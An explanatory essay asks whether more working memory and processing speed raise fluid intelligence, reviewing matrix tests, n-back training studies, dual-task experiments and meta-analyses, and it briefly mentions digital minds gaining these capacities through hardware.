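# Does adding memory and speed to a mind raise its general problem-solving ability?

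## General ability, component capacities and transfer

General problem-solving ability is how well a mind solves unfamiliar problems across many domains. People who can hold more in mind at once, or who react faster, tend to do better on reasoning tests, but the reason is less clear. Memory and speed may be part of what makes someone good at new problems, in which case adding to them should help. Or memory, speed and reasoning may all depend on something else, such as the effort a person puts into the tests, and then extra memory alone would do little.

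The answer matters beyond psychology because of digital minds, which are AI systems or copies of human brains that run on computers. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues point out in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, that a digital mind can get more memory and speed from more or better hardware. If memory and speed raise general problem-solving ability, such a mind could improve quickly, perhaps using each improvement to obtain the next.

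### What a reasoning test measures

The psychological measure closest to general problem-solving ability is fluid intelligence. Epifania, Brancaccio and colleagues (2026), in *Generation of rule-based matrices with the matRiks package*, define it in the usual way, as the ability to solve new reasoning problems that depend little on schooling or culture. Its counterpart, crystallized intelligence, is the knowledge and skill a person has built up. An adolescent may reason as well as an adult on new problems and still know far less.

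Raven's Progressive Matrices is among the best-known tests of fluid intelligence. Each problem shows a grid of abstract figures, usually three by three, with one cell empty, and the test-taker picks the missing figure from a set of options. A simple grid might look like this.

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| white triangle | striped circle | black square |
| white circle | striped square | black triangle |
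| white square | striped triangle | ? |

Epifania and colleagues describe how a solver typically works through a grid puzzle with one figure missing. The solver scans the whole grid and sees that the same few shapes and fillings recur. Comparing neighbouring figures along the top row suggests that the filling changes from white to striped to black, and that each row holds one triangle, one circle and one square. The solver checks that both rules hold in the middle row, then applies them to the bottom row. The missing figure must be a black circle, because the filling sequence ends in black and the row already has a square and a triangle. Good wrong options would include a striped circle and a black square, so that a solver who has found only one of the rules still has to guess.

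Harder problems combine more rules or use logical ones, such as that the third cell contains only the shapes shared by the other two. None of these problems requires vocabulary or school knowledge. The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) add in *Universal Intelligence* that the correct answer is the one predicted by the simplest pattern, so the solver also has to judge which of several explanations is simplest. Psychologists usually convert intelligence test scores to the IQ scale, which has an average of 100 and commonly a standard deviation of 15, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. About two thirds of people then score between 85 and 115.

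Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would also cover animals and machines. They collected definitions from psychologists and reduced them to one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". As a formula, this becomes

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

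Nobody can compute this sum, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method exists for calculating K. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats the measure as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly. The definition still shows how narrow a matrix score is, since a matrix test samples one kind of very short-lived environment, in which the test-taker looks at a grid, chooses an answer and moves on. Legg and Hutter call such tests static because they do not directly measure how well someone learns from feedback over time. An IQ score is also relative. If everyone's reasoning improved equally, the average on a freshly normed test would still be 100, whereas an absolute measure would rise for everyone.

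The Legg-Hutter definition is useful for studying memory and speed mainly because it treats intelligence as the effect of a mind's capacities, whatever those are, so more memory counts only if the agent then achieves more. Other scales include the capacities in the score. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) rates AI systems on ten equally weighted components, including working memory and speed, so a system that merely got faster could score higher without reasoning any better. Standard IQ batteries do this too. The modern Stanford-Binet, for example, includes working memory as one of its five areas. Such totals are poor measures for this question because some of the gain from extra memory would come by definition. A test of reasoning alone is a better outcome measure, though a narrow one.

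### Working memory, recall and processing speed

A component capacity is one resource that thinking draws on, such as working memory, the limited store that holds and manipulates information during a task. Repeating a string of digits mainly tests how much people can hold. Complex span tasks, the most common measure according to *Validating an Online Portuguese Battery to Measure Working Memory Capacity*, make people hold and process information at the same time. *Human performance across decision making, selective attention, and working memory tasks* describes an automated version of one such task, operation span. Participants memorise a sequence of up to seven letters, and between letters they judge whether sums such as "(2 × 5) − 9 = 2" are correct. They then pick out the letters, in order, from a grid of twelve. The sums are easy, but they make it hard to keep rehearsing the letters.

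Recall is the retrieval of facts and experiences from long-term memory. *Release of cognitive and multimodal MRI data including real-world tasks* describes the Rey auditory verbal learning test, in which an examiner reads a list of 15 words aloud five times and asks the participant to recall them after each reading. The examiner then reads a different list and asks for the original words again. Thirty minutes later, the examiner asks for the original words once more, this time without warning. A participant who scores low on this delayed test may never have stored the words properly, or may have stored them but be unable to retrieve them. Hendrycks and colleagues treat storage and retrieval as separate abilities.

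Processing speed is how quickly a mind carries out simple mental steps. A standard test is four-choice reaction time. In the version used in *Characterizing cognitive aging in humans with links to animal models*, a number from 1 to 4 appears on a screen after a wait of one to three seconds, and the participant presses the matching key. The score is the average time of the correct responses over 40 trials. Such tasks are so easy that everyone can get them right with care, so they can distinguish people only by speed. *Binet's Error* describes the analogy behind much of this research, in which people doing such tasks supposedly run the same program on faster or slower processors, and a faster processor would help with every mental task.

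Whether extra speed helps can depend on how much time is available. A mind that runs the same steps twice as fast will finish more problems before a deadline, but with unlimited time it may solve exactly the same ones as the slower mind. Legg and Hutter argue that an agent with a very long time available could solve a difficult problem by trying a vast number of solutions, which might not take much intelligence. In their view, intelligence depends on how quickly an agent learns and adapts within the limits the problem sets.

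### Capacity and strategy

People can get better at a memory task without getting more memory. The n-back task, a common exercise in working memory training, shows how. Items appear one at a time, and the participant responds whenever the current item matches the one n steps earlier. Most beginners cope with 2-back and find 3-back extremely hard. Malinovitch, Jakoby and Ahissar (2020), in *Training-induced improvement in working memory tasks results from switching to efficient strategies*, trace the difficulty to the way beginners go about it. They keep the last three items in order of arrival, and with every new item they move the whole row back one place. It is less work to leave the items where they are, overwrite only the oldest, and keep track of which position comes next. For someone doing 3-back who has just seen D, S and R, memory would develop like this:

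| New letter | Compare with | Memory after moving the row | Memory after overwriting one |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | D | S, R, B | B, S, R |
| N | S | R, B, N | B, N, R |
| R | R (match) | B, N, R | B, N, R |

Both methods hold three letters, but overwriting changes at most one of them per step, whatever n is, so it places much less demand on the same store.

Malinovitch and colleagues taught the overwriting method to 14 people, using a version of the task with circles in different positions. After two sessions, these people performed as well as 14 others who had practised for 40 sessions without instruction. Judging by their own reports, the successful learners in the untaught group had discovered the same method themselves. The groups were small and the untaught one came from an earlier study, so this was not a randomised comparison. Still, if two sessions of instruction can match 40 sessions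 of practice, a larger store explains little of the improvement. *Strategy mediation in working memory training in younger and older adults* cautions that evidence of strategy use does not rule out growth in capacity as well. A good strategy might even hinder that growth by removing the strain that could have produced it.

A trick for n-back helps with n-back and perhaps a few similar tasks, while a larger memory store should help with any thinking that uses it.

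### Transfer and comparison groups

Transfer is improvement on something a person has not trained. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, define near transfer as transfer between closely related domains and far transfer as transfer between loosely related ones. Someone who practises 2-back shows near transfer if they then do better at 3-back, and far transfer if they do better on an IQ test. The definitions are qualitative and leave some cases doubtful, but Gobet and Sala consider these two examples indisputable.

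Far transfer is the relevant test of general ability. If a larger working memory makes people better at reasoning, then anything that enlarges it should raise their scores on reasoning tests they haven't practised. A lack of far transfer after training could mean that memory does not help reasoning, but it could also mean that the training did not enlarge memory, which the n-back experiment makes quite likely.

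Studies often report improvements as an effect size, written g, which is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so an effect of 0.2 is 3 points, as when a trained group gains 5 points and its comparison group gains 2. This conversion gives only a rough sense of size. University students vary less in ability than the whole population does, so 0.2 standard deviations among students is fewer than 3 points. And the untaught n-back group improved by more than three standard deviations at the task they had practised, which does not mean they gained 45 IQ points.

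Some of what looks like improvement on a reasoning test is familiarity with the test. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025) cites several meta-analyses of this effect. People who retake an identical ability test gain 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations on average, or about 6 IQ points. With an alternate version of the test, they gain 0.22 to 0.23, or a little over 3 points. Researchers who test people before and after training could therefore report a gain even if the training did nothing. Comparison with a passive control group, which takes both tests without the training, corrects for this practice effect.

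Expectations can still affect the results. People who have spent weeks on a memory course know they have been trained, and may try harder or persist longer on the tests. *Supporting Visual Working Memory in Healthy Aging* lists effort, motivation and persistence among the ways expectations could change a score. For *Expectation effects in working memory training* (2022), researchers led by the psychologist Jocelyn Parong gave participants either positive or negative expectations before a long training study. Parong told CNN (2022) that those who expected their cognition to improve "did indeed improve". Gobet and Sala put the placebo effect on far-transfer tests after working memory training at 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations at most, or 2 to 3 IQ points. This is a small effect, but the far-transfer gains that researchers dispute are often no larger.

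An active control group deals with the problem by doing another plausible activity for as long as the trained group trains. Under Gobet and Sala's strict standard, the activity should be mentally demanding, participants should believe in it, and it should lack only the ingredient under test. For working memory training, they suggest visual search that adapts to the participant's level. Biographical questionnaires, which one laboratory often gave its control subjects, do not meet this standard.

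Some researchers doubt that the choice between active and passive control groups matters. Au and colleagues pooled earlier meta-analyses and found no meaningful difference between the two. Gobet and Sala reply that several of those meta-analyses counted the same studies, and that the pooling mixed near with far transfer. In their own analyses, placebo effects are slight or absent in near transfer and absent in video-game training, but always present in far transfer from working memory training. So some studies may not need an active control, but one is needed most when measuring reasoning after memory training.

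### One test and the ability behind many

Even a well-controlled gain on a reasoning test need not be a gain in reasoning. A score reflects the ability behind the test, skills that help on that test alone, and some luck on the day. As a rough model, for any test i,

score(i) = a(i) × ability + skill(i) + error

where a(i) stands for how strongly the test depends on the ability. Take a matrix test, a number series test and a verbal analogies test, with values for a of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If a person's ability rises by half a standard deviation, the three scores should rise by 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. Now suppose the person has only learned that the rows of matrix problems often contain one each of three shapes. The matrix score might rise by the same 0.40 while the other two stay where they were. A researcher who gave only the matrix test could not tell these cases apart.

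Test preparation seems to have the same narrow effect. According to Sommer and Arendasy, coaching raises scores by 0.33 to 0.64 standard deviations, or 5 to nearly 10 IQ points, but improves only the specific skills people trained, not broader abilities. They favor the explanation that test-takers learn which solution method suits which kind of item. Eye-movement recordings from one experiment are consistent with this, showing that people switched to more efficient methods after a tutorial. A coached candidate who gains 8 points on matrices has become more familiar with matrix problems, rather than that much better at solving unfamiliar ones.

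Gobet and Sala therefore want researchers to give several tests of each ability and estimate statistically what the scores have in common. Long series of tests can tire participants, and the estimates need large samples, for which Gobet and Sala recommend trials across several laboratories. They also suggest measuring one or two abilities at a time instead of many. They say even a plain average of several tests would improve on the field's current standards.

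## Why larger memory capacity and better reasoning go together

Working memory scores predict reasoning scores better than any other simple measure psychologists have tried. The best-known demonstration is Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal's 1990 paper, *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?!* They tested more than 2,000 people in four samples on reasoning problems such as verbal analogies and memory tasks such as repeating digits. The participants were American Air Force recruits, according to Scientific American's *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning*. In one memory task, the recruits briefly saw three letters on a computer screen and had to carry out a simple operation on them. Kyllonen and Christal estimated what the reasoning tests had in common and what the memory tasks had in common, and found that the two correlated at 0.80 to 0.90.

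A correlation of 0 means one score doesn't help predict the other, and a correlation of 1 means it predicts the other perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation that the two scores have in common, which is 72% for a correlation of 0.85.

### The size of the correlation

Later estimates of the correlation between working memory capacity and intelligence vary widely. Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (2023), in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, review three from 2005. Phillip Ackerman and colleagues pooled 86 samples and got 0.48. Michael Kane and colleagues limited their analysis to 14 data sets that measured fluid intelligence in particular and estimated each ability from several tests, and got 0.72. Klaus Oberauer and colleagues reanalysed Ackerman's data, correcting what they considered methodological mistakes, and got 0.85. Depending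 on the estimate, the two abilities share between 23% and 72% of their variation.

Some of this gap probably arises because a single test measures an ability imperfectly. Suppose memory and reasoning correlate at 0.85, and a researcher gives one memory task that correlates at 0.7 with memory and one matrix test that correlates at 0.8 with reasoning. The two scores will correlate at only 0.48 (0.7 × 0.85 × 0.8), because each also reflects skills that help with that test alone. Studies that combine several tests of each ability avoid most of this reduction.

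Other features of the studies push the correlation up. Kyllonen and Christal used arithmetic word problems to measure reasoning and mental arithmetic to measure memory, so anyone good at arithmetic had an advantage on both. Motivation can also raise the correlation. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* (Chuderski, 2022) describes a study in which the correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.74 after the researchers controlled for motivation, anxiety, openness to experience and age.

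Time limits may matter even more. In another experiment that Chuderski describes, memory shared 100% of its variation with reasoning when the reasoning tests had strict time limits, but only 36% when people had almost unlimited time. Under time pressure, few people reach the last and hardest problems, which need the most advanced reasoning. The test then largely measures how quickly people handle easier problems, which relies more on attention and immediate memory. So the near-perfect correlations come from conditions that favour memory, though even 36% is a substantial overlap.

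### Four explanations

None of these figures shows whether a larger memory causes better reasoning. The simplest explanation is that memory limits reasoning. Frischkorn and Oberauer (2020), in *Intelligence Test Items varying in Difficulty...*, call this the capacity hypothesis, which holds that how much people can keep active in working memory determines how well they do on intelligence tests. If so, more memory should improve reasoning immediately, until something else becomes the limit.

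Alternatively, memory and reasoning may have a common cause. Motivated people may try harder at both kinds of test, or some property of the brain may affect both. Adding memory would then not improve reasoning. Chuderski thinks there are probably many such causes. He finds it equally plausible that intelligence determines how well people do on simple tasks.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a third explanation, process overlap theory. Every mental test draws on some general processes for controlling attention and others specific to a domain, such as words or images. Memory and reasoning tests correlate because they draw on many of the same general processes. On this view, general intelligence is only a summary of several abilities and, as *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* puts it, "does not represent a psychological attribute". *In Search of the Executive Cognitive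 Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains that, under the theory, people can make up for a weak specific process with another from the same domain, but they cannot make up for a weak general process with a strong one.

Suppose a problem requires success at three general processes, and someone's chances of success are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. Under this rule, their chance of solving the problem is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 41%. Raising the weak process to 0.9 would lift this to 73%, while making one of the strong processes perfect would lift it only to 45%. The benefit of more memory therefore depends on whether memory was the weak point.

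Han van der Maas and colleagues suggested in 2006 that abilities might instead reinforce one another as children develop. A child who can hold more in mind learns to reason sooner, and better reasoning supplies ways of organising what the child has to remember. In a stripped-down version of their model, the two abilities settle at

memory = M + 0.3 × reasoning

reasoning = R + 0.3 × memory

where M and R are the levels each would reach without help from the other, and 0.3 is an arbitrary choice. If M rises by 1 point, memory eventually rises by 1.1 and reasoning by 0.33. Abilities can correlate in this way even if M and R are unrelated. Extra memory would help reasoning, but only gradually, through what the person goes on to learn.

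| Explanation | Effect on reasoning if only memory improves |
|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Immediate improvement, until another limit takes over |
| Common cause | None |
| Overlapping processes | Large if memory was the weak point, otherwise small |
| Mutual reinforcement | Gradual improvement through learning |

### What memory does in a matrix problem

In 1990, Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell wrote two computer programs that solved problems from Raven's matrices. According to Little, Lewandowsky and Craig (2014) in *Working memory capacity and fluid abilities*, each program looked for features that corresponded from one figure to the next and copied these correspondences into a working memory buffer, where any rule that fitted them became active. It then used the active rules to construct the missing figure and searched the answer options for the closest match.

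To solve the grid of triangles, circles and squares from the previous section, such a program would have to keep the fillings rule in the buffer while it worked out the shapes rule, and then keep both until it constructed the missing figure. Carpenter and colleagues found that the number of rules in a problem explained 57% of the variation in how often people solved it.

The weaker program, FAIRAVEN, performed like an average test-taker, and the stronger one, BETTERAVEN, matched the best. The two differed in more than buffer size. BETTERAVEN also had better control over its own processing and included a type of rule that FAIRAVEN lacked, in which a feature appears in the third figure only if it appears in exactly one of the first two. The programs show why a solver needs somewhere to keep rules and partial answers, but they don't show that a bigger store would turn an average solver into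 an excellent one.

Little and colleagues measured memory with several tasks and found that memory scores mattered most on the hardest problems, as we might expect if memory is what limits people. Jennifer Wiley and colleagues had used only one memory task and found no such trend. Some researchers took this kind of result as evidence against the idea that holding rules in memory explains success on the test.

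Frischkorn and Oberauer then showed that neither result could settle the matter. They modelled the chance of solving a problem with eight answer options as

P = 1/8 + 7/8 × 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

where θ is the person's ability, β is the difficulty of the problem, and α is how sharply the problem separates people of different ability. The 1/8 is the chance of guessing correctly. The formula makes P change fastest where ability and difficulty are about equal, so a problem separates people best when it is neither too easy nor too hard for them. Frischkorn and Oberauer simulated thousands of samples of 250 people, always assuming that memory underlay reasoning ability. The correlation with memory rose with difficulty in some samples, fell in others, and stayed level in the rest.

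### Taking capacity away

Researchers can test more directly whether reasoning depends on working memory by giving people a second task that occupies some of it while they reason. Most of these experiments start from a model by Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch, in which working memory has a store for speech, a store for images and locations, and a central executive that directs attention and controls processing.

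Hagemann and colleagues gave 60 students at Heidelberg University 18 problems from the advanced version of Raven's matrices while a metronome ticked once a second. They randomly divided the students into four groups. One group had to say a random number from 0 to 9 on every beat, which loads the central executive because people must keep avoiding patterns. A second group repeatedly counted from 1 to 4, which occupies the store for speech. A third pressed four keys in clockwise order, which occupies the store for locations, and the last ignored the metronome.

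Only producing random numbers detectably lowered matrix scores. The students who counted or pressed keys did about as well as those who ignored the metronome. The random-number task explained 15% of the variation in scores, even though only a quarter of the students had it. The published statistics imply that these students scored about one standard deviation below the others, or roughly three fewer correct answers out of 18. A common cause alone cannot explain this, since the students' general ability and other lasting traits had not changed. Some of what working memory tasks measure therefore contributes to reasoning.

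Hagemann and colleagues also tested how much the same loads harm memory itself. They gave another 60 students the same secondary tasks alongside three memory tasks. In one, students saw letters such as A, L, C and had to shift each letter along the alphabet, to give B, M, D. The loads explained 32%, 36% and 48% of the variation on the three tasks, or about 40% on average. Hagemann and colleagues conclude that reasoning and working memory cannot be the same thing, because the loads affected memory two to three times as much as reasoning.

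This comparison is slightly uneven because the 40% covers all differences among the four groups, including the harm that counting and key pressing did to two of the memory tasks. The equivalent figure for matrices is 13%. For the random numbers alone, the gap is much smaller, with 15% for matrices and 17% to 30% for the memory tasks. A combined analysis of both experiments confirmed that memory suffered more than reasoning. But the percentages depend on how demanding the secondary task is, so they do not measure the share of ordinary differences in reasoning that memory causes.

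It is also unclear which mental processes the random-number task disrupted. The task requires people to remember which numbers they have used recently, suppress habits such as counting upwards, and choose another number every second. Hagemann and colleagues accept that it interferes with a set of processes. The harmless tasks help narrow this down, since they should have filled the memory stores while leaving control mostly free. But with 15 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

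Evidence from brain damage also suggests that control matters more than simple storage. *Working Memory and Fluid Intelligence*, by Conway, Getz and colleagues, describes patients who could repeat only two digits but "functioned rather normally on a wide range of complex cognitive tasks". In healthy people, tasks that combine storage with processing predict complex thinking better than tasks that test storage alone. In one study, remembering the last words of sentences while reading them aloud correlated at 0.59 with a verbal aptitude test, compared with 0.35 for remembering a plain list of words.

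A secondary task can also slow people down. In an earlier experiment with the easier, standard version of Raven's matrices, people who counted backwards took longer to solve the problems but made few extra mistakes. Hagemann and colleagues suggest that memories fade unless attention keeps refreshing them, and a second task takes some of that attention. On an easy problem, people can compensate by working more slowly. On a hard one, they have too much to refresh and forget part of the solution before they can use it.

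### Dividing the problem

Occupying people's memory while they reason shows that reasoning needs memory. To test whether people usually fail because they lack memory, researchers can make the problem less demanding, as John Duncan and colleagues did in *Complexity and compositionality in fluid intelligence* (2017).

Duncan and colleagues used small grids of four cells, with one cell empty. Each figure had three features, and each feature followed its own simple rule. People drew the missing figure instead of choosing from a set of options. They could work out one feature, draw it, and move on to the next, so they didn't have to keep the unfinished answer in memory. In one experiment they also had as much time as they liked. *Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood* (O'Brien, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) reports that adults with low fluid intelligence still did badly, but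 that most of the errors disappeared when each problem was split into three grids with one feature in each.

Duncan's explanation is that these adults had trouble with cognitive segmentation, his term for dividing a complex problem into parts that can be attended to separately. *Cognitive segmentation and fluid intelligence* (MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, 2017) reports that scores on the modified test still correlated strongly with scores on a traditional test of fluid intelligence. If people had differed on the traditional test mainly because of memory and speed, that correlation should have been weak.

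O'Brien and colleagues repeated the experiment with 115 children aged 6 to 10. Every child solved ten problems in each format, and the researchers scored the 30 features in each set separately.

| | Whole problem | Divided problem |
|---|---|---|
| Features drawn correctly | 56% | 89% |
| Features drawn in the wrong version, per child | 7.8 | 1.7 |
| Time before starting to draw | 11.5 seconds | 6.8 seconds |

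The children's most common mistake was to draw a version of the feature that appeared in the grid but did not belong in the empty cell. They seem to have lost track of which parts to compare, even though the experimenter had shown them, on easier examples, how to work through a problem one feature at a time. Doing the divided problems first did not help them with the whole ones either. Learning to divide a problem may therefore be harder than learning a trick such as overwriting in the n-back task, which people picked up in two sessions.

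Among adults, those with low fluid intelligence gained most from the divided format, presumably because the others were already dividing the problems themselves. But children gained about equally, whatever their reasoning scores. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that children of this age may all behave like the lower-scoring adults.

These experiments have two weaknesses as evidence about memory. First, O'Brien and colleagues point out that the formats may still have differed in how much memory they required. Someone looking at a whole problem sees three features and has to ignore two of them, which could itself use working memory. Second, the children's experiment did not compare drawing the answer with ordinary multiple-choice matrices, so it cannot show how much drawing helped, though any help was clearly not enough.

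### Losing capacity and adding it

Together, the load experiments and the divided problems suggest that losing capacity can hurt reasoning, although adding capacity does not help. If a problem requires people to hold three things in mind at once, someone who can hold four will fail when a secondary task ties up two of their places. A fifth place would not help this person, because four were already enough. If they still cannot solve the problem without the secondary task, something else is stopping them, such as not seeing how to divide it.

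The effect of losing memory capacity is therefore poor evidence about the effect of gaining it. The bottleneck and process-overlap explanations both predict that a random-number task will interfere with solving matrix problems, and so does mutual reinforcement, once the abilities have developed. The three explanations make different predictions about what extra memory would do. The evidence on that is weaker, because nobody in these experiments acquired a larger memory. Letting people draw the answer bit by bit comes closest, since it leaves them less to remember.

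The asymmetry cannot hold for every problem. If a problem requires someone to hold six things in mind at once and they can manage only four, room for two more might be what they need. How often this happens depends partly on how well people divide problems, because dividing a problem well leaves less to hold at any moment. Process overlap theory fits this pattern quite well. It holds that one general process cannot stand in for another, which would explain why reducing the load on memory did so little for people who could not divide the problem.

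### Memory, control and relations

Dividing a problem is a job for working memory if the term includes the central executive, which directs attention, because division is largely a matter of attending to the right part at the right time. Someone who believes that reasoning is little more than working memory can defend that view by using the term this broadly. But working memory then includes much of what people usually mean by reasoning, so a high correlation between the two is not surprising, and the view no longer implies that a bigger store would help.

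Control of attention also has problems as an explanation. Chuderski reports that the usual tests of it are often unreliable, and that the correlations with intelligence come mostly from a single test. *Which working memory functions predict intelligence* (2008) found that the specific cost of switching between tasks was unrelated to intelligence. The paper instead favours the view that working memory builds relations by temporarily binding things together.

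Chuderski similarly suggests that fluid intelligence may amount to representing the key relations in a problem correctly and for long enough to use them. To understand that Tom gave Ann a cat, a person has to keep track of who gave and who received, as well as remember Tom, Ann and the cat. Chuderski thinks the brain has trouble keeping three or more of these bindings between items and roles stable.

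His best evidence is a series of experiments that removed the reasoning from a task step by step. The original task gave people three pairs, such as A > B, from which they had to work out the order of four letters.

| What people had to do | Correlation with fluid intelligence |
|---|---|
| Work out the order of all four letters | 0.55 |
| Recognise one of the pairs written in reverse, such as B < A | 0.67 |
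| Recognise one of the pairs exactly as shown | 0.58 |
| Match two letters and the slash between them, which could lean either way | 0.46 |
| Match two letters with nothing between them | None |

Recognising a pair of letters requires no inference and involves almost nothing to divide into parts, yet the correlation was as strong as for the original task. This is difficult to explain if fluid intelligence is mainly the ability to divide problems. Effort alone does not explain it well either, because effort should also have helped with the plain letters. But the last task may have been too easy to show differences between people. These results are also only correlations, since nobody's ability to represent relations was changed experimentally.

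Chuderski's account can also explain most of the other results. Splitting a problem into three grids leaves fewer relations to keep track of at once, and producing random numbers would disrupt whatever keeps them stable. He reads Duncan's experiment as evidence that combining relations also matters, and expects both abilities to contribute. If he is right, the number of things a person can store matters less than whether they can remember where each one belongs, so someone who could remember more letters but mixed up their positions would be no better at matrix problems.

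Chuderski calls his proposal a working hypothesis. He says it would gain strong support if practice on very simple relation tasks led to lasting improvement on several tests of fluid intelligence.

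## Training working memory

Psychologists cannot enlarge a person's working memory directly, so they have people practise hard memory tasks for several weeks in the hope of enlarging it. They then check whether those people also do better on reasoning tests, an effect called far transfer.

### The dual n-back task

The best-known exercise of this kind is dual n-back, a version of the n-back task with two streams of items. The person hears a letter while a square appears in one of eight positions on a screen, and has to compare both with what came n steps earlier. A typical version comes from *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*, by Redick, Shipstead and colleagues (2013). The letter and the square last half a second, and the person then has two and a half seconds to respond. The left key means that the position matches, and the right key means that the letter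 matches. In a dual 2-back, six steps might go like this:

| Step | Letter | Position of the square | Compare with | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | top left | – | none |
| 2 | T | middle right | – | none |
| 3 | K | bottom left | step 1 | right key |
| 4 | P | middle right | step 2 | left key |
| 5 | K | bottom left | step 3 | both keys |
| 6 | T | top left | step 4 | none |

The last step is easy to get wrong because both T and the top left position have come up before, but not two steps ago. The person has to remember when each item occurred, not just that it did, and to update two letters and two positions every three seconds.

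The task gets harder as people improve. After each block of about 20 steps, the program raises n by one if the person got more than 90% right in both streams, and lowers it by one if accuracy fell below 70%. Someone who has mastered 2-back therefore spends the time on 3-back or 4-back, near the limit of their ability. A session has 20 blocks and takes about half an hour.

### The 2008 result and two attempts to repeat it

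Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues made the dual n-back task famous with *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008). Young adults practised it for about 25 minutes a day over 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, and took a matrix test before and after. They improved more on the matrices than people who had not trained, and the difference explained 7% of the variation in the later scores, according to Hagemann and colleagues. The gain also seemed to grow with more days of practice. The result was striking because earlier attempts to raise fluid intelligence had mostly failed, and several companies put dual n-back into their brain-training programs.

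Redick and colleagues found several problems when they looked at the four training lengths separately. The 8-day groups took a different matrix test from the others. The 12-, 17- and 19-day groups took the same test, but the 19-day groups had 20 minutes for it and the other two had 10. The gains after 8 and 12 days were not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced them. The apparent steady increase with practice could equally be two studies that found an effect and two that did not. Some of the groups had only seven or eight members. The control groups were passive, so expectation and effort could have contributed to the gains.

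Redick and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 73 young adults. For 20 sessions, 24 of them practised dual n-back and 29 practised a visual search task, in which they had to find an F among Es and Ts and report which way it faced. The search task was a good active control because it also got harder as people improved, and previous research had found that people with larger working memories are no better at it. Another 20 people did no training. Everyone took 17 tests before, halfway through and after, including eight tests of reasoning with words, numbers and shapes.

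Both trained groups got better at what they practised, but neither improved more than the untrained group on any of the 17 tests. The dual n-back training would still have looked successful if researchers had relied on participants' own reports. Ten of the 23 dual n-back trainees who answered the question said the study had changed how they carried out their daily activities, compared with 5 of 49 in the other groups. One wrote that it had become easier to memorise orders at work.

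Thompson, Waskom and colleagues got much the same result in *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* (2013), with more practice than anyone had done in the 2008 study. Twenty people trained on dual n-back, 19 trained on tracking several moving objects, and 19 did no training. The n-back group more than doubled its score on the trained task, and those retested six months later had kept the improvement. But the group's average on Raven's matrices went from 13.3 to 13.2 out of 17. On a second matrix test, the object-tracking group gained more than the n-back group.

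### How large a gain to expect

These experiments were too small to rule out a useful effect. Suppose that the correlation of 0.72 between working memory and fluid intelligence, one of the middling estimates, arises entirely because memory causes reasoning. Suppose also that training raises working memory by 0.3 standard deviations, which is about what trained people gain on memory tasks they have not practised. Reasoning should then rise by

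0.72 × 0.3 ≈ 0.22 standard deviations, or about 3 IQ points.

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people this takes in each group is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.22² ≈ 320,

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. With 20 people in each group, the chance of detecting the effect is only about one in ten. And a difference between two groups of 20 has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly 10 IQ points, to count as significant. A small study that does detect a gain of 3 points will therefore report one about three times too large.

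The calculation treats the whole correlation as the effect of memory on reasoning, so the expected gain would be smaller if the two share a common cause or if reasoning influences memory. It also assumes that memory gained through training works like the memory people already have, and that the benefit appears at once. The figure of 320 further assumes that researchers measure reasoning without error and compare only the final scores. If they used a single matrix test that correlates at 0.8 with reasoning, they would see a gain of about 0.17 instead of 0.22 and would need more than 500 people per group. Adjusting for each person's score before training can halve the number needed if scores before and after training correlate at about 0.7.

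Even with that reduction, an experiment needs about 160 people per group to detect a gain of 3 points, and Redick and colleagues had fewer than 30. They could expect to detect effects as large as those Jaeggi's team had reported, so their failure to do so is evidence against effects of that size, but it provides little evidence either way about a gain of 3 points.

### What the pooled studies show

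Pooling many small experiments overcomes the problem, as long as they do not all share the same faults. In a 2015 meta-analysis with the same title as the 2008 paper, *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, Jacky Au and colleagues pooled 20 studies of n-back training in healthy adults. They found a small but significant gain in fluid intelligence of 0.24, almost exactly what the calculation above predicts, with a margin of error from 0.11 to 0.38.

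*Reliable gains?* (Bogg and Lasecki, 2015) examined the studies behind this number. Groups averaged about 20 people, which gave a typical study an 11% chance of detecting an effect of 0.24. Twenty of the 24 comparisons were individually compatible with no effect. Bogg and Lasecki saw no sign that researchers had withheld disappointing results, and they accepted 0.24 as the most precise estimate available at the time. Correcting for the small size of the studies gave an estimate of 0.11, but its margin of error (from −0.56 to 0.78) was too wide for the result to be conclusive.

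Other critics thought the estimate was too high. Rodas, Asimakopoulou and Greene (2024) summarise their complaints in *Can we enhance working memory?* One was that Au's team had ignored differences between the groups before training. For example, if a trained group goes from 103 to 104 on a test while its control group goes from 100 to 102, comparing only the final scores puts the trained group 2 points ahead, even though the control group improved more.

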